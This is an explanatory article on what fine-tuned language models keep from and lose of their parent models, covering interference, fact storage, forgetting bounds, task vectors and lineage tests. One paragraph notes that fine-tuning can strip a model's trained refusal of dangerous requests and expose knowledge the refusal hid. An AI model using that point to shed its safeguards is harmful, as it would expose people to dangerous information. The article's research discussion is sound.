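# What fine-tuning keeps and what it overwrites in a parent model

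## What a parent model knows and what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained neural network. The original network is the parent, and the fine-tuned one is its child. Almost every language model in public use is a child. Its developers first trained a general model on a very large amount of text, then trained it further, usually for a much shorter time, to answer questions, solve mathematics problems or refuse dangerous requests.

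The child starts as a copy of the parent, with everything the parent learned, but it may lose some of that during fine-tuning. In 1989, psychologists working with very small networks reported that a network learning a second set of sums could lose the first almost at once. They named this effect catastrophic interference, and it also occurs in large language models. By contrast, Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that fine-tuning leaves a model's decisive properties unchanged: its vocabulary, knowledge, cultural leanings and memorised texts. Câmara founded a company that develops its own language models and so has an interest in the claim. The preprint's main measurements concern only the vocabulary, so experiments are needed to determine how far the claim holds for the other properties.

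### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It does this using numbers called weights. Training changes these weights, so whatever a model retains from its training is stored in them.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, w, and only two possible continuations of the phrase "England has the capital city of": London and Dublin. It gives London the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which at w = 0 is 0.5. The training text continues with London. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text, is −ln p, or 0.693; a perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. The gradient is the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss rises as w rises. In this model it equals p − 1, or −0.5, so raising w lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope:

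new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, w goes from 0 to 0.05, the probability of London rises to 0.512 and the loss falls to 0.668. With a learning rate of 1, w goes from 0 to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.622 and the loss falls to 0.474.

Training a real model does this for billions of weights at once, using the average loss over a batch of text. As in the toy example, the slope is accurate only close to the current weights, so a very large step can raise the loss. The formula also has no term for what the model learned earlier, so each step is meant to lower the loss on the current batch regardless of how it changes the model's predictions on other text.

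### Pretraining and what comes after it

Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of general text such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller model has seven billion weights and was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, or roughly 850 per weight, in about 1.4 million gradient steps of about 4.2 million tokens each. Recent production systems likewise use hundreds to thousands of tokens per weight, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), although about 20 would make the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers pay for the extra training because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

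Continued pretraining trains a model on different text with the same task, predicting the next token. Developers often call a large, planned round of it midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, a sixtieth as many as pretraining, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. In the seven-billion-weight model, the learning rate had fallen to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining. Midtraining raised it to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly seven times as high, and then lowered it to zero. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as enhancing particular abilities "while maintaining foundational competencies", which implies that those competencies could be lost.

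In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply prompts and the answers they want. Training minimises the average of −ln π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. This is the toy example's loss, summed over the tokens of an answer. The prompt usually serves only as context. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a recipe for a small model of the older OLMo 2 family in which the loss counts only the assistant's tokens.

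Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the supplied answers with a score. For example, the model writes several answers to the same mathematics problem, a checker scores them, and a gradient step makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the source of the training text as the basic division in the field. SFT learns from text that comes from outside, while RL learns from text that the current model produced. Outside text can demonstrate something the model would hardly ever write unprompted, but RL can only reward what the model already produces at least occasionally. Between SFT and RL, many pipelines include preference tuning, which shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse.

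*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mathematically rewrites SFT as a form of RL in which only the exact reference answer earns a reward, equal to one divided by the probability the model gave it. An answer with probability 0.5 earns a reward of 2, and one with probability 0.01 earns 100. In this reading, SFT reinforces the supplied text most strongly where the parent was least likely to write it.

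These later stages are short by comparison. Ettinger and colleagues took about 47 days to put their 32-billion-weight model through pretraining, midtraining and a further stage on long documents, and about nine days for SFT, preference tuning and RL together. Much of the nine days went to repeat runs with different settings. For SFT, they tried four learning rates in parallel, because researchers cannot yet work out from theory which one a given parent needs.

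### Staying close to the parent

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P × ln(P/Q)

Suppose the parent model assigns a probability of 0.9 to London and 0.1 to Dublin. If the child assigns 0.8 and 0.2, its KL divergence from the parent is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If the child assigns 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.51. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping parent and child in the formula changes the 0.51 to 0.37. Because KL divergence compares outputs, it can be small even when many weights have changed, and it depends on the prompts used for the comparison.

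RL often uses KL divergence as a penalty to limit how far the child moves from the parent. In the general form that Jiang and colleagues give, training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(child‖parent), where developers choose β. They explain the penalty mainly as a way to keep training stable. The penalty can be small. The OLMo 2 recipe sets β at 0.01, so the large shift in the example, from 0.9 to 0.5, would subtract 0.005 from the reward.

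Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how the weights can change instead. A layer multiplies its input x by a large table of weights, W₀. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) left W₀ untouched and trained a small add-on beside it, the product of two thin tables B and A, so that the layer's output becomes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the child starts out behaving exactly like the parent. In the 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, a square table with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while a pair of tables of rank 4 (four columns in B, four rows in A) has about 98,000. By adapting only some of GPT-3's tables, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each child from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

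Anyone who has the LoRA update BA can subtract it to recover the parent's weights. While the update is applied, however, BAx can outweigh or cancel the parent weights' contribution, W₀x. A LoRA fine-tuned model can therefore fail a question that the parent answered, even if it still contains all of the parent's weights.

### Facts, skills and trained behaviour

The word knowledge covers at least three different things in this field, and a child can keep one while it loses another.

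Suppose a parent model can complete a sentence that asks for the capital of England, and a hospital fine-tunes it on discharge letters. If the child model still completes the sentence with London, it has kept the fact. If it replies with something that looks like a discharge letter but can pick London from a list of four cities, it still has the fact, but the ordinary question no longer brings it out. If no phrasing works, and the child needs as much training as a model that never met the fact, the fact is lost. A small change can be enough to cause a wrong answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports a test in which a model given the phrase from this example ranked London first among all tokens, with Kuala Lumpur, Beijing and Dublin all in the first fifty. The answer changes if another city moves above London, even if the link from England to London is as strong as ever.

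Skills such as arithmetic or French are less all-or-nothing, because they consist of many regularities that can decay separately. For example, a child model fine-tuned only on English answers may start replying in English to French questions. Its developers can test whether it still knows French by starting the reply with a few French words. If the child continues fluently, the training changed which language it chooses but not its ability to write French. If it gets verb endings wrong however the reply begins, it has lost part of the skill.

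Models refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent largely because of examples and rewards that developers add after pretraining. A child model fine-tuned on legal contracts may still refuse. It may comply when the request looks like a contract clause but refuse the same request in ordinary chat, which means it can still refuse but the new format doesn't trigger the refusal. Or it may comply everywhere until someone trains it to refuse again. Refusal differs from the other cases because it can hide knowledge. The parent may have known the chemistry all along, so fine-tuning that removes the refusal can also expose that knowledge.

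### Subject as key, answer as value

Researchers know most about how models store facts, but they are fairly sure only of the outline, and they disagree about how well the process is understood. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) calls it "well understood", while *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026), from a few months earlier, calls it "far from being well understood".

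Language models are mostly transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading each feed-forward part as a memory with two tables. Each key in the first table responds to some pattern in the input. The matching value in the second table is then added to the output in proportion to that response, which makes certain next words more likely. Graduate students examined the texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys sampled from a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as texts ending in a range of times. But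 a typical input triggered hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair, so a single pair rarely corresponds to a single fact.

Facts about named things fit the scheme more directly, with the subject as the key and the answer as the value. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Across 1,000 factual statements, they scrambled the subject's name with random noise, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the model's original internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the subject's last token, raised the probability by 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward parts. They also rewrote one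 feed-forward table so that the key for the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, retrieved Paris.

The model still has to bring the answer to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces this process in prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the representation of its last token. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the end of the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then selects the attribute that fits, Apple. Recall can fail at any of these steps, and it can fail at the later ones even when the stored attributes are intact.

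Hochman and colleagues complicate the first step. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for the smallest set of layers that must process "Angela Merkel" for the model to name German as her mother tongue, while feeding the other layers the internal states for Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one alternative set that also worked. They suggest that an edit like the one to the Space Needle may succeed because it affects a necessary stage of processing, which need not be where the fact is stored. They did not fine-tune either model, but the alternative sets give some reason to expect that a child model could lose the usual path to a fact and keep another.

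Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes a stored fact as a standing disposition. The link from Michael Jordan to basketball is in the weights even when the model isn't processing anything about Jordan, and it takes the right trigger to bring it out. A wrong answer shows only that the trigger failed on that occasion, not that the link is missing. As Palit and colleagues put it, a loss of performance need not be a loss of knowledge. We therefore need to ask what a child model keeps from its parent, and whether something it stops showing is actually gone.

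## Why learning one thing damages another

Fine-tuning can damage what the parent knew because it changes weights that the old knowledge also uses. This damage is called interference. To measure it, compute the loss on some old data, train on new data only, and compute the loss on the old data again:

interference = old loss after the new training − old loss before it

A positive result means damage, and zero means the new training did not affect the old knowledge. A negative result means the new training helped with the old questions, which is called backward transfer. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, give the example of a network that learns to pronounce English words. If it already knows GAVE, training on HAVE teaches it a different vowel for almost the same letters and can make it mispronounce GAVE. Training on SAVE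 would more likely improve its pronunciation of GAVE.

New learning disturbs old memories in people too, but usually slowly. Robert French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) describes a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. People learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually. Interference from new learning is called catastrophic when the loss of old memories is large and fast.

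### First the ones, then the twos

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), the psychologists who named the effect, trained a network to add. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with about 2,600 connections. They first taught it the 17 sums of single digits that contain a 1, such as 1+3 and 9+1, until it made no mistakes. Then they taught it the 17 that contain a 2 and kept testing it on the first set.

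Hetherington and Seidenberg report that the network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. French reports that it then fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network, and its performance collapsed in the same way. They put 1+2 only in the ones set and 2+1 only in the twos set, so the sets didn't overlap and each had 16 sums. Over five runs, the network went from answering all 16 ones sums correctly to an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos and 2.8 after five passes.

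The network was large enough for the task. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed all the sums together in random order, the same network learned every one of them, and it could learn the products too. So some weights give the right answers to both the ones and the twos, but training on the ones and then on the twos moved the network away from those weights.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same weakness in a different task. Ratcliff trained networks to reproduce items presented one after another, and counted a good copy as recognition. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as new ones arrived. They also had trouble telling studied items from new ones, and more learning could make this worse. French recounts Sharkey and Sharkey's explanation that a network that has learned enough items may learn to copy any input, so that every item counts as recognised.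 Such a network would pass a test made up only of old items, even though it could no longer tell them from new ones.

In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that children aren't taught arithmetic this way, with all the ones first and then never again. They also found that the network relearned the ones faster than it learned sums it had never been trained on, so some trace of the ones must have survived. The objection to the schedule is fair if the network is meant to model a child, but it applies much less to fine-tuning, where developers commonly stop training on general text and switch to something narrower.

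### Overlapping representations

French traces catastrophic forgetting to overlap between distributed representations. In a distributed representation, many units together represent each item, and those units also help represent other items. Training on a new item adjusts the connections of the units active for it, including connections that old items use.

The addition network shows how large the overlap can be. Each digit switched on three neighbouring input units, and consecutive digits shared two of their three. The plus sign had its own unit, so every sum switched on seven units. The old sum 1+3 and the new sum 2+3 share six of their seven units (two from the first digit, three from the second, and the plus sign), but the network must answer 4 to one and 5 to the other.

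A short calculation turns this overlap into an amount of damage. Write a_old and a_new for the patterns of active units that feed a layer, and d for the slope of the new loss with respect to that layer's output. One gradient step on the new item, with learning rate η, then changes the layer's output for the old item by

−η × (a_old·a_new) × d

The dot product a_old·a_new multiplies the two patterns entry by entry and adds up the results. For units that are either on (1) or off (0), it counts the units that are on in both patterns. The patterns for 1+3 and 2+3 share 6 units, and the pattern for 2+3 has 7 units on. So in the first layer, a step that shifts the signals for 2+3 shifts those for 1+3 by six-sevenths as much. The old sum 1+9 and the new sum 8+2 share only the plus sign, so the signals for 1+9 shift by one-seventh as much as those for 8+2. If two patterns share no units, the layer's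 output for the old item doesn't change.

This suggests reducing the damage by making the patterns overlap less. French's method, activation sharpening, slightly strengthens the most active hidden units for each item and weakens the others, so that fewer units represent each item. It reduced forgetting considerably as long as the network did not have too many items to learn. In a model called ALCOVE, each hidden unit responds only to inputs within an adjustable distance. Widening that distance increases the overlap and therefore the interference, while narrowing it far enough gives each input practically its own units and eliminates the interference.

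Reducing the overlap between words also reduces generalisation. Training on SAVE helps with GAVE only because the two words share units, and a network that kept every word apart would have to learn each pronunciation from scratch. French reports that sparse coding, in which few units are active at once, made networks worse at handling new examples and at telling items apart. A memory has to take in new information without damaging the old, a problem researchers call the dilemma between stability and plasticity. A lookup table is perfectly stable, because writing one entry doesn't change the others, but it can't generalise to anything that isn't in the table.

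### What one gradient step does to the old loss

Overlap between active units describes one layer at a time, while gradients describe the whole network. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_old the gradient on the old data, both at the current weights.

A training step on the new data moves the weights by −η g_new. To see what this does to the old loss, approximate the old loss near the current weights by its slope and its curvature. For any small move m,

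change in old loss ≈ g_old·m + ½ mᵀH_old m

H_old is a table that records how each slope of the old loss changes as each weight moves. The expression mᵀH_old m combines these entries into the curvature along the move. Putting −η g_new in place of m gives

change in old loss ≈ −η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀH_old g_new

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, so the first term is negative and the old loss tends to fall, which is called backward transfer. If they point in opposing directions, the first term is positive and the old loss tends to rise. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first term but quadruples the curvature term, which grows with the square of the rate.

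For a perfectly learned fact, the first term is zero because the old loss is at its minimum, where its slope is zero in every direction. The loss can only rise or stay level from there, so new training can't improve the fact and may damage it. The dot product of the two gradients is zero whether the next step will ruin the fact or leave it untouched, so telling these cases apart requires the curvature.

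A model with two weights is small enough to check by hand. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and its loss is half the squared error. With weights (1,1), it outputs 2 for the input (1,1). Suppose 2 is correct, so the old loss and its gradient are both zero.

Suppose we now teach the model to answer 0 to the input (1,0). It answers 1, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1,0). With η = 1, the step changes the weights to (0,1). The model now answers 0 to the new input, but its answer to the old input (1,1) has dropped from 2 to 1, and the old loss has risen from 0 to ½. In the formula, the first term is zero. For this kind of model, the curvature along a gradient is the square of the gradient's dot product with the old input. Here (1,1)·(1,0) = 1, so the second term is ½ × 1² × 1² = ½, which equals the rise in the old loss.

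Now we start again from weights (1,1) and teach the model to answer 2 to the input (1,−1). It currently answers 0, so the error is −2 and the gradient is −2 × (1,−1), or (−2,2). With η = 0.5, the weights become (2,0). The model now answers 2 to the new input and still answers 2 to the old one. The formula gives the same result, since (1,1)·(−2,2) = 0 and both terms are zero. Each weight changed by 1, twice as much in total as in the harmful case, but the old answer stayed the same because the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is zero.

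The formula is exact here because this model's loss is a perfect parabola. The loss of a real network is less regular. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change to the weights would wreck earlier learning, and cites Kolen and Pollack, who found that tiny changes to the starting weights of a network with only nine weights could greatly alter how long it took to learn. This supports the idea of cliffs only indirectly, because they measured learning time and not forgetting, but it is a reason to distrust an approximation based only on the loss very near one setting of the weights.

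### Predicting what a language model will forget

A language model's probabilities never reach 1, so it never learns a fact perfectly. In the toy model that chooses between London and Dublin, setting the single weight w to 4.6 gives London a probability of 0.99. Training the model on text that continues with Dublin, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers that probability only to 0.989 in the first step. It is still 0.87 after 28 steps, but after 56 steps Dublin is more likely than London.

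At the halfway point, the margin shows the damage to the model's knowledge of the fact more clearly than the loss does. The margin is the log probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer, and the model answers correctly as long as the margin is above zero. In the toy model the margin equals w, and by step 28 it has already dropped from 4.6 to 1.9. Its slope with respect to w is 1 however well the model knows the fact, so a first-order model, which uses only slopes, can still estimate how the margin changes.

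In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested such approximations on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their main design, a model learned 320 invented facts, each linking a made-up entity to one of four labels. It then learned 128 more such facts, usually in 40 gradient steps with LoRA, while Su and Zhang tracked the margins of 64 of the earlier facts. In another version, they tracked 64 true facts the model knew from pretraining while teaching it false statements about other subjects.

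They ran the second round once as a reference. Then they repeated it with the same batches in the same order, but nudged the weights in one of eight directions, and recorded how each fact's margin changed. They could predict the effect of a nudge in any mixture of the eight directions by adding up these responses. The correlations between the predicted and measured changes were 0.974 to 0.998.

Yet five preregistered forecasts of forgetting based on this method failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as the largest one used to check the method. More careful measurement near the starting point would not have solved this. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can match perfectly around the starting point, in their values and any number of derivatives, and still differ in how probable a later event is.

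They therefore asked for less. Their revised method does not trace the course of forgetting but puts an upper limit on the probability that a fact's margin falls below a boundary just above zero. The probability is over the order of the training batches, which differs from run to run. Let a be the distance between the boundary and the lowest margin that the fact reaches in the reference run. R measures how much the fact's responses to nudges change during the run, in the same units. If R is smaller than a, the limit is

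exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

where V is a cautious estimate of how much the random batches make the margin vary, and c is the most that a single step can contribute. As an invented example, with a = 0.7, R = 0.2, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the limit is about 0.012. Leaving R out would give 0.0004, a far more confident promise.

Su and Zhang tested both versions in 112 conditions, which differed in model, data, learning rate and random seed. In 14 of them, the version without R gave a guarantee that was too strong for at least one fact. This happened for 34 facts in total, all with R at least as large as a. The full version gives no guarantee for such facts, and its guarantees held in all 112 conditions. They covered 23.8% of the facts, and the models forgot none of these in 34,256 checks, each of which followed one fact through one run.

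A simpler rule worked just as well. Facts with R < a made up 31% of the total, and the models forgot none of them in 44,976 checks. The most important factor was therefore whether a fact's sensitivity to weight changes stayed steady during the run. If it didn't, a slope measured along one run was a poor guide to the next. Many facts that failed the R < a test survived anyway, so a large R signals a risk of forgetting but doesn't reliably predict it.

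Su and Zhang noticed the pattern in R only after seeing much of the data. They then ran two more tests, planned in advance. The full version held in all 43 new conditions, but the version without R failed on only three facts, too few to show much about where failures occur. The results also cover only runs of 40 or 80 plain gradient steps. With Adam, the more elaborate update rule that most developers use, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. The method also takes a lot of compute. For 40 steps, the measurements took as much as 38 complete training runs, compared with 59 for repeating the training and counting how often a fact survives.

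In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-Rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2025) use associations between new tasks and old examples to forecast which old examples an update will damage. These associations can be arranged in a table with a row for each new task, a column for each old example, and the damage in each cell. The table has low rank if every row is a weighted sum of the same few patterns. With a single pattern, the damage is the harmfulness of the task times the fragility of the example. If one task raises the loss on two old examples by 0.1 and 0.3, and another task raises it by 0.2 on the first, then it should raise the loss on the second by 0.6. A developer could then measure the damage from a new task on a few old examples and predict the rest of the row.

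Su and Zhang point out that a method of this kind ranks examples by risk but doesn't estimate how likely any one of them is to survive. The ranking is enough to decide which facts to watch or rehearse, but a hospital needs to know the probability that its model will still give the right maximum dose of a drug.

### Are shared weights bound to cause forgetting?

McCloskey and Cohen suspected that the damage reflected a fundamental limit. According to French, they and Ratcliff attributed it to the single set of shared weights, which also lets networks generalise. The argument is that old knowledge depends on the weights and new learning changes them, so new learning must damage old knowledge.

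Changing a model's weights doesn't always change its old answers. In the two-weight model, learning the input (1,−1) changed both weights but left the old answer at 2. Learning the new input (1,0) did change the old answer, but this was avoidable. The weights (0,2) give the correct answers to both inputs, 2 for the old input (1,1) and 0 for (1,0). The gradient step didn't reach these weights because part of it ran along the old input. The gradient (1,0) is the sum of (½,½), which changes the old answer, and (½,−½), which doesn't. Dropping the first part and doubling the step against the second takes the weights from (1,1) to (0,2).

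This works only if the model has room for the new fact. In the two-weight example, the first two facts determine both weights. The answer to a third input, (0,1), is now 2, and if the correct answer is anything else, learning it must damage at least one of the others. A larger model has more directions in which its weights can change, but each independent fact it must answer exactly removes one. Sparse distributed memory, an older design that spreads each item over a small share of its storage, behaves similarly. French notes that it forgets gradually until it reaches a critical load, beyond which retrieval suddenly becomes impossible.

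Spare capacity alone doesn't prevent forgetting either. McCloskey and Cohen tried networks with different numbers of hidden units, and all of them still forgot. Nothing in ordinary training steers changes towards the spare directions. Mixing old examples into the new ones does, because a step that harms the old examples then raises the training loss. Another way to reduce forgetting is to separate the internal patterns. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes a technique called prototype biasing, in which a second network learns a typical pattern for each kind of answer. Training then moves the hidden pattern of each new item towards the typical pattern for its answer and away from the pattern of the previous item. This reduced forgetting significantly, even though each item was still spread over many units.

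Pretraining can also produce the separation without any special technique. McRae and Hetherington first trained networks on a random sample from a domain with many regularities. According to French, catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning. The likely reason is that the networks had already learned the regularities from the sample, so new items fitted them and required little change. The ones sums were nothing like a random sample of arithmetic. A network can get all of them right by adding one to the other number, a rule that the twos sums contradict.

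This is encouraging for language models, since a parent is trained on an enormous sample of text before anyone fine-tunes it. But that training helps most when the new material follows patterns the parent has already learned. A contract in slightly unusual English requires small adjustments. The birthplace of someone who never appeared in the parent's training text follows from no rule, so the model has to store it as a separate association, probably in weights that already hold the birthplaces of people with similar names. French identifies similar inputs with very different answers as the kind of problem most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting.

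## What the child keeps and how lineage studies measure it

Because interference is worst where old and new material conflict, a child usually keeps some of the parent's knowledge and loses other parts. This is selective inheritance. To measure it, sort the questions that the parent answers correctly into kinds, and compute for each kind

share kept = questions that both parent and child answer correctly / questions that the parent answers correctly

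Suppose a parent model correctly answers 100 questions about geography and 100 about medicine, and its child still correctly answers 95 of the geography questions and 60 of the medicine questions. The inheritance is selective because the child keeps a different share of correct answers in each subject, 0.95 in geography and 0.60 in medicine. The overall share, 0.775, doesn't show that most of the loss is in medicine.

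Some studies count individual answers in this way. Lineage studies start instead from a legal problem. A company that suspects a competitor of selling a fine-tuned copy of its model has to prove that the competitor's model descends from its own, so it needs a feature that fine-tuning reliably preserves.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, described fine-tuning by the difference it makes to the weights, which they called a task vector:

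τ = θ_C − θ_P

Here θ_C is all the weights of the child and θ_P is all the weights of the parent. In the two-weight model, changing the weights from (1,1) to (0,2) lowered the answer to the input (1,0) from 1 to 0 and left the answer to the input (1,1) at 2. The task vector of that change is (−1,1). Subtracting it from the parent's weights gives (2,0), which raises the answer to (1,0) from 1 to 2 and again leaves the answer to (1,1) at 2.

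Ilharco and colleagues found that such arithmetic also steers large networks. Adding the task vectors of several children to the parent gives one model that does well on all their tasks, and subtracting a task vector makes the model worse at that task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, note that subtraction leaves accuracy on other tasks roughly unchanged. They also give the formula for analogies. If a new task is to A as B is to C, its task vector is approximately

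τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C)

For example, developers with no French contracts to train on could take the task vector for summarising English contracts, add the one for French news, and subtract the one for English news.

Adding the vectors works only if they don't interfere with each other. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition relies on different tasks using approximately orthogonal sets of directions in the weights. The harmless training step in the two-weight model met the same condition.

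One possible explanation is that a large network behaves almost linearly near the parent's weights, so small changes add up. Ortiz-Jiménez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* using CLIP, a family of models that link images to text. They replaced each fine-tuned network with its linear approximation around the parent. Accuracy after adding task vectors dropped significantly, so the nonlinear part of the network also contributes, although the linear versions did better at subtraction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the success of task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, which arises during pretraining and means that distinct directions in the weights control the model's behaviour on separate groups of inputs. If a parent were perfectly disentangled, its children would differ from it only on the inputs of their new task.

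### Matching a child to its parent

Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, worked on picking out a child's parent from a list of candidates. For each candidate, they used its slopes to predict what fine-tuning would have done to its output on an input x:

predicted output = f_P(x) + ∇f_P(x) · (θ_C − θ_P)

where f_P(x) is the candidate's own output and ∇f_P(x) is the slope of that output with respect to each weight. If the candidate is the true parent, the prediction should land near the child's actual output. With the wrong candidate, the slopes have nothing to do with the weight difference, and the prediction is usually no closer than the candidate's own output, or even further away. Yu and Wang also trained a separate network, the lineage detector, to recognise true pairs from their weights and internal features.

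In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned seven ResNet-18 parents (18-layer image classifiers) through three generations, first on pictures of letters, then clothing, then letters and digits. Guessing would pick the right parent about 14% of the time. Choosing the candidate whose outputs and features were most similar to the fine-tuned model's was right for 90.5% of children and 86.3% of great-grandchildren. Adding the prediction step raised these figures to 98.9% and 96.8%, and the lineage detector reached 99.1% and 97.8%.

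Matching a child to its parent became harder as the learning rate or the number of training steps rose, since both move the child further from the parent. But individual layers can keep traces of their origin. Yu and Wang built a network from layers of several vision transformers and fine-tuned it, and the detector still identified the source of every layer.

Layer by layer, a child's weights stay recognisably close to its parent's, and this holds over several generations. That is good evidence that fine-tuning builds on inherited weights rather than replacing them, but it doesn't show what the child can still do with them. The method also has a weakness in court, because it ranks a list of candidate parents, and one comes first even if none is the real parent.

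### The balance test of Shang and colleagues

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to give a yes-or-no answer to whether one model descends from another. Borrowing an idea from genetics, they reason that a child model inherits some of its parent's knowledge and fine-tuning changes or discards the rest, so the two portions together should account for everything the parent knew.

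To represent the changed portion, they build a third network, the evolution model, with the weights

θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C

where θ_0 stands for the weights from which the parent's own training began. The term θ_P − θ_C is the task vector with its sign reversed, so the evolution model is the parent's starting point with the effect of fine-tuning subtracted. The claimed balance is

K_P(parent) = K_P(child) + K_P(evolution model)

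where K_P stands for a model's knowledge of what the parent learned, which Shang and colleagues estimate from its responses to a set of probe inputs.

In the two-weight model, suppose the parent started from weights (0,0) and ended at (1,1), and the child has weights (0,2). The evolution model then has weights (0,0) + (1,1) − (0,2) = (1,−1). On the input (1,0), the parent outputs 1, the child 0 and the evolution model 1. On (1,1), they output 2, 2 and 0. On both inputs, the child's and evolution model's outputs add up to the parent's, so the evolution model's output is exactly what the child lost.

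The probe inputs depend on the type of model. For image classifiers, Shang and colleagues use typical images of each class and boundary images, for which the parent gives two classes equal probability. Fine-tuning tends to move the boundaries between classes, so even modest changes to the model show up in its responses to boundary images. For diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, Shang and colleagues feed in 1,000 captioned photographs and record the features in a late layer.

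Language models need a different approach because a child may split text into different tokens than its parent does, in which case their internal states don't line up. Shang and colleagues therefore compare written responses. They take 50 prompts from each of six datasets, covering areas such as general questions, mathematics and reasoning, and collect five responses to each prompt, or 1,500 per model. The parent then converts all three models' responses into lists of numbers.

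A small trained network, the encoder, condenses each model's responses into a single vector: h_P for the parent, h_C for the child and h_Δ for the evolution model. Another trained network, the fusion network Φ, combines h_C and h_Δ. The final score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's vector:

S = cos(h_P, Φ(h_C, h_Δ))

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are orthogonal. Shang and colleagues train both networks together on known pairs, so that true parent-child pairs score higher than other pairs by a margin of 0.2.

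### Scores across generations

For ResNet-18, Shang and colleagues built more than 500 models, starting from 60 parents that they had trained on pictures of flowers, dogs or assorted objects. They trained the encoder and the fusion network on 80% of the parent–child pairs and tested them on the rest. The table gives the scores at which each relationship was most common, as ranges across the three picture collections.

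| Relationship to the child | Typical score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated model | about 0–0.20 |

These gaps allow two thresholds. A score above 0.3 indicates descent of some kind, and one above 0.7 indicates a direct parent. With the lower threshold, the test identified at least 99% of true descendants across three generations and misclassified at most 2% of unrelated models as descendants. It was almost as accurate in a simulated theft in which a tenth of the weights were deleted before fine-tuning.

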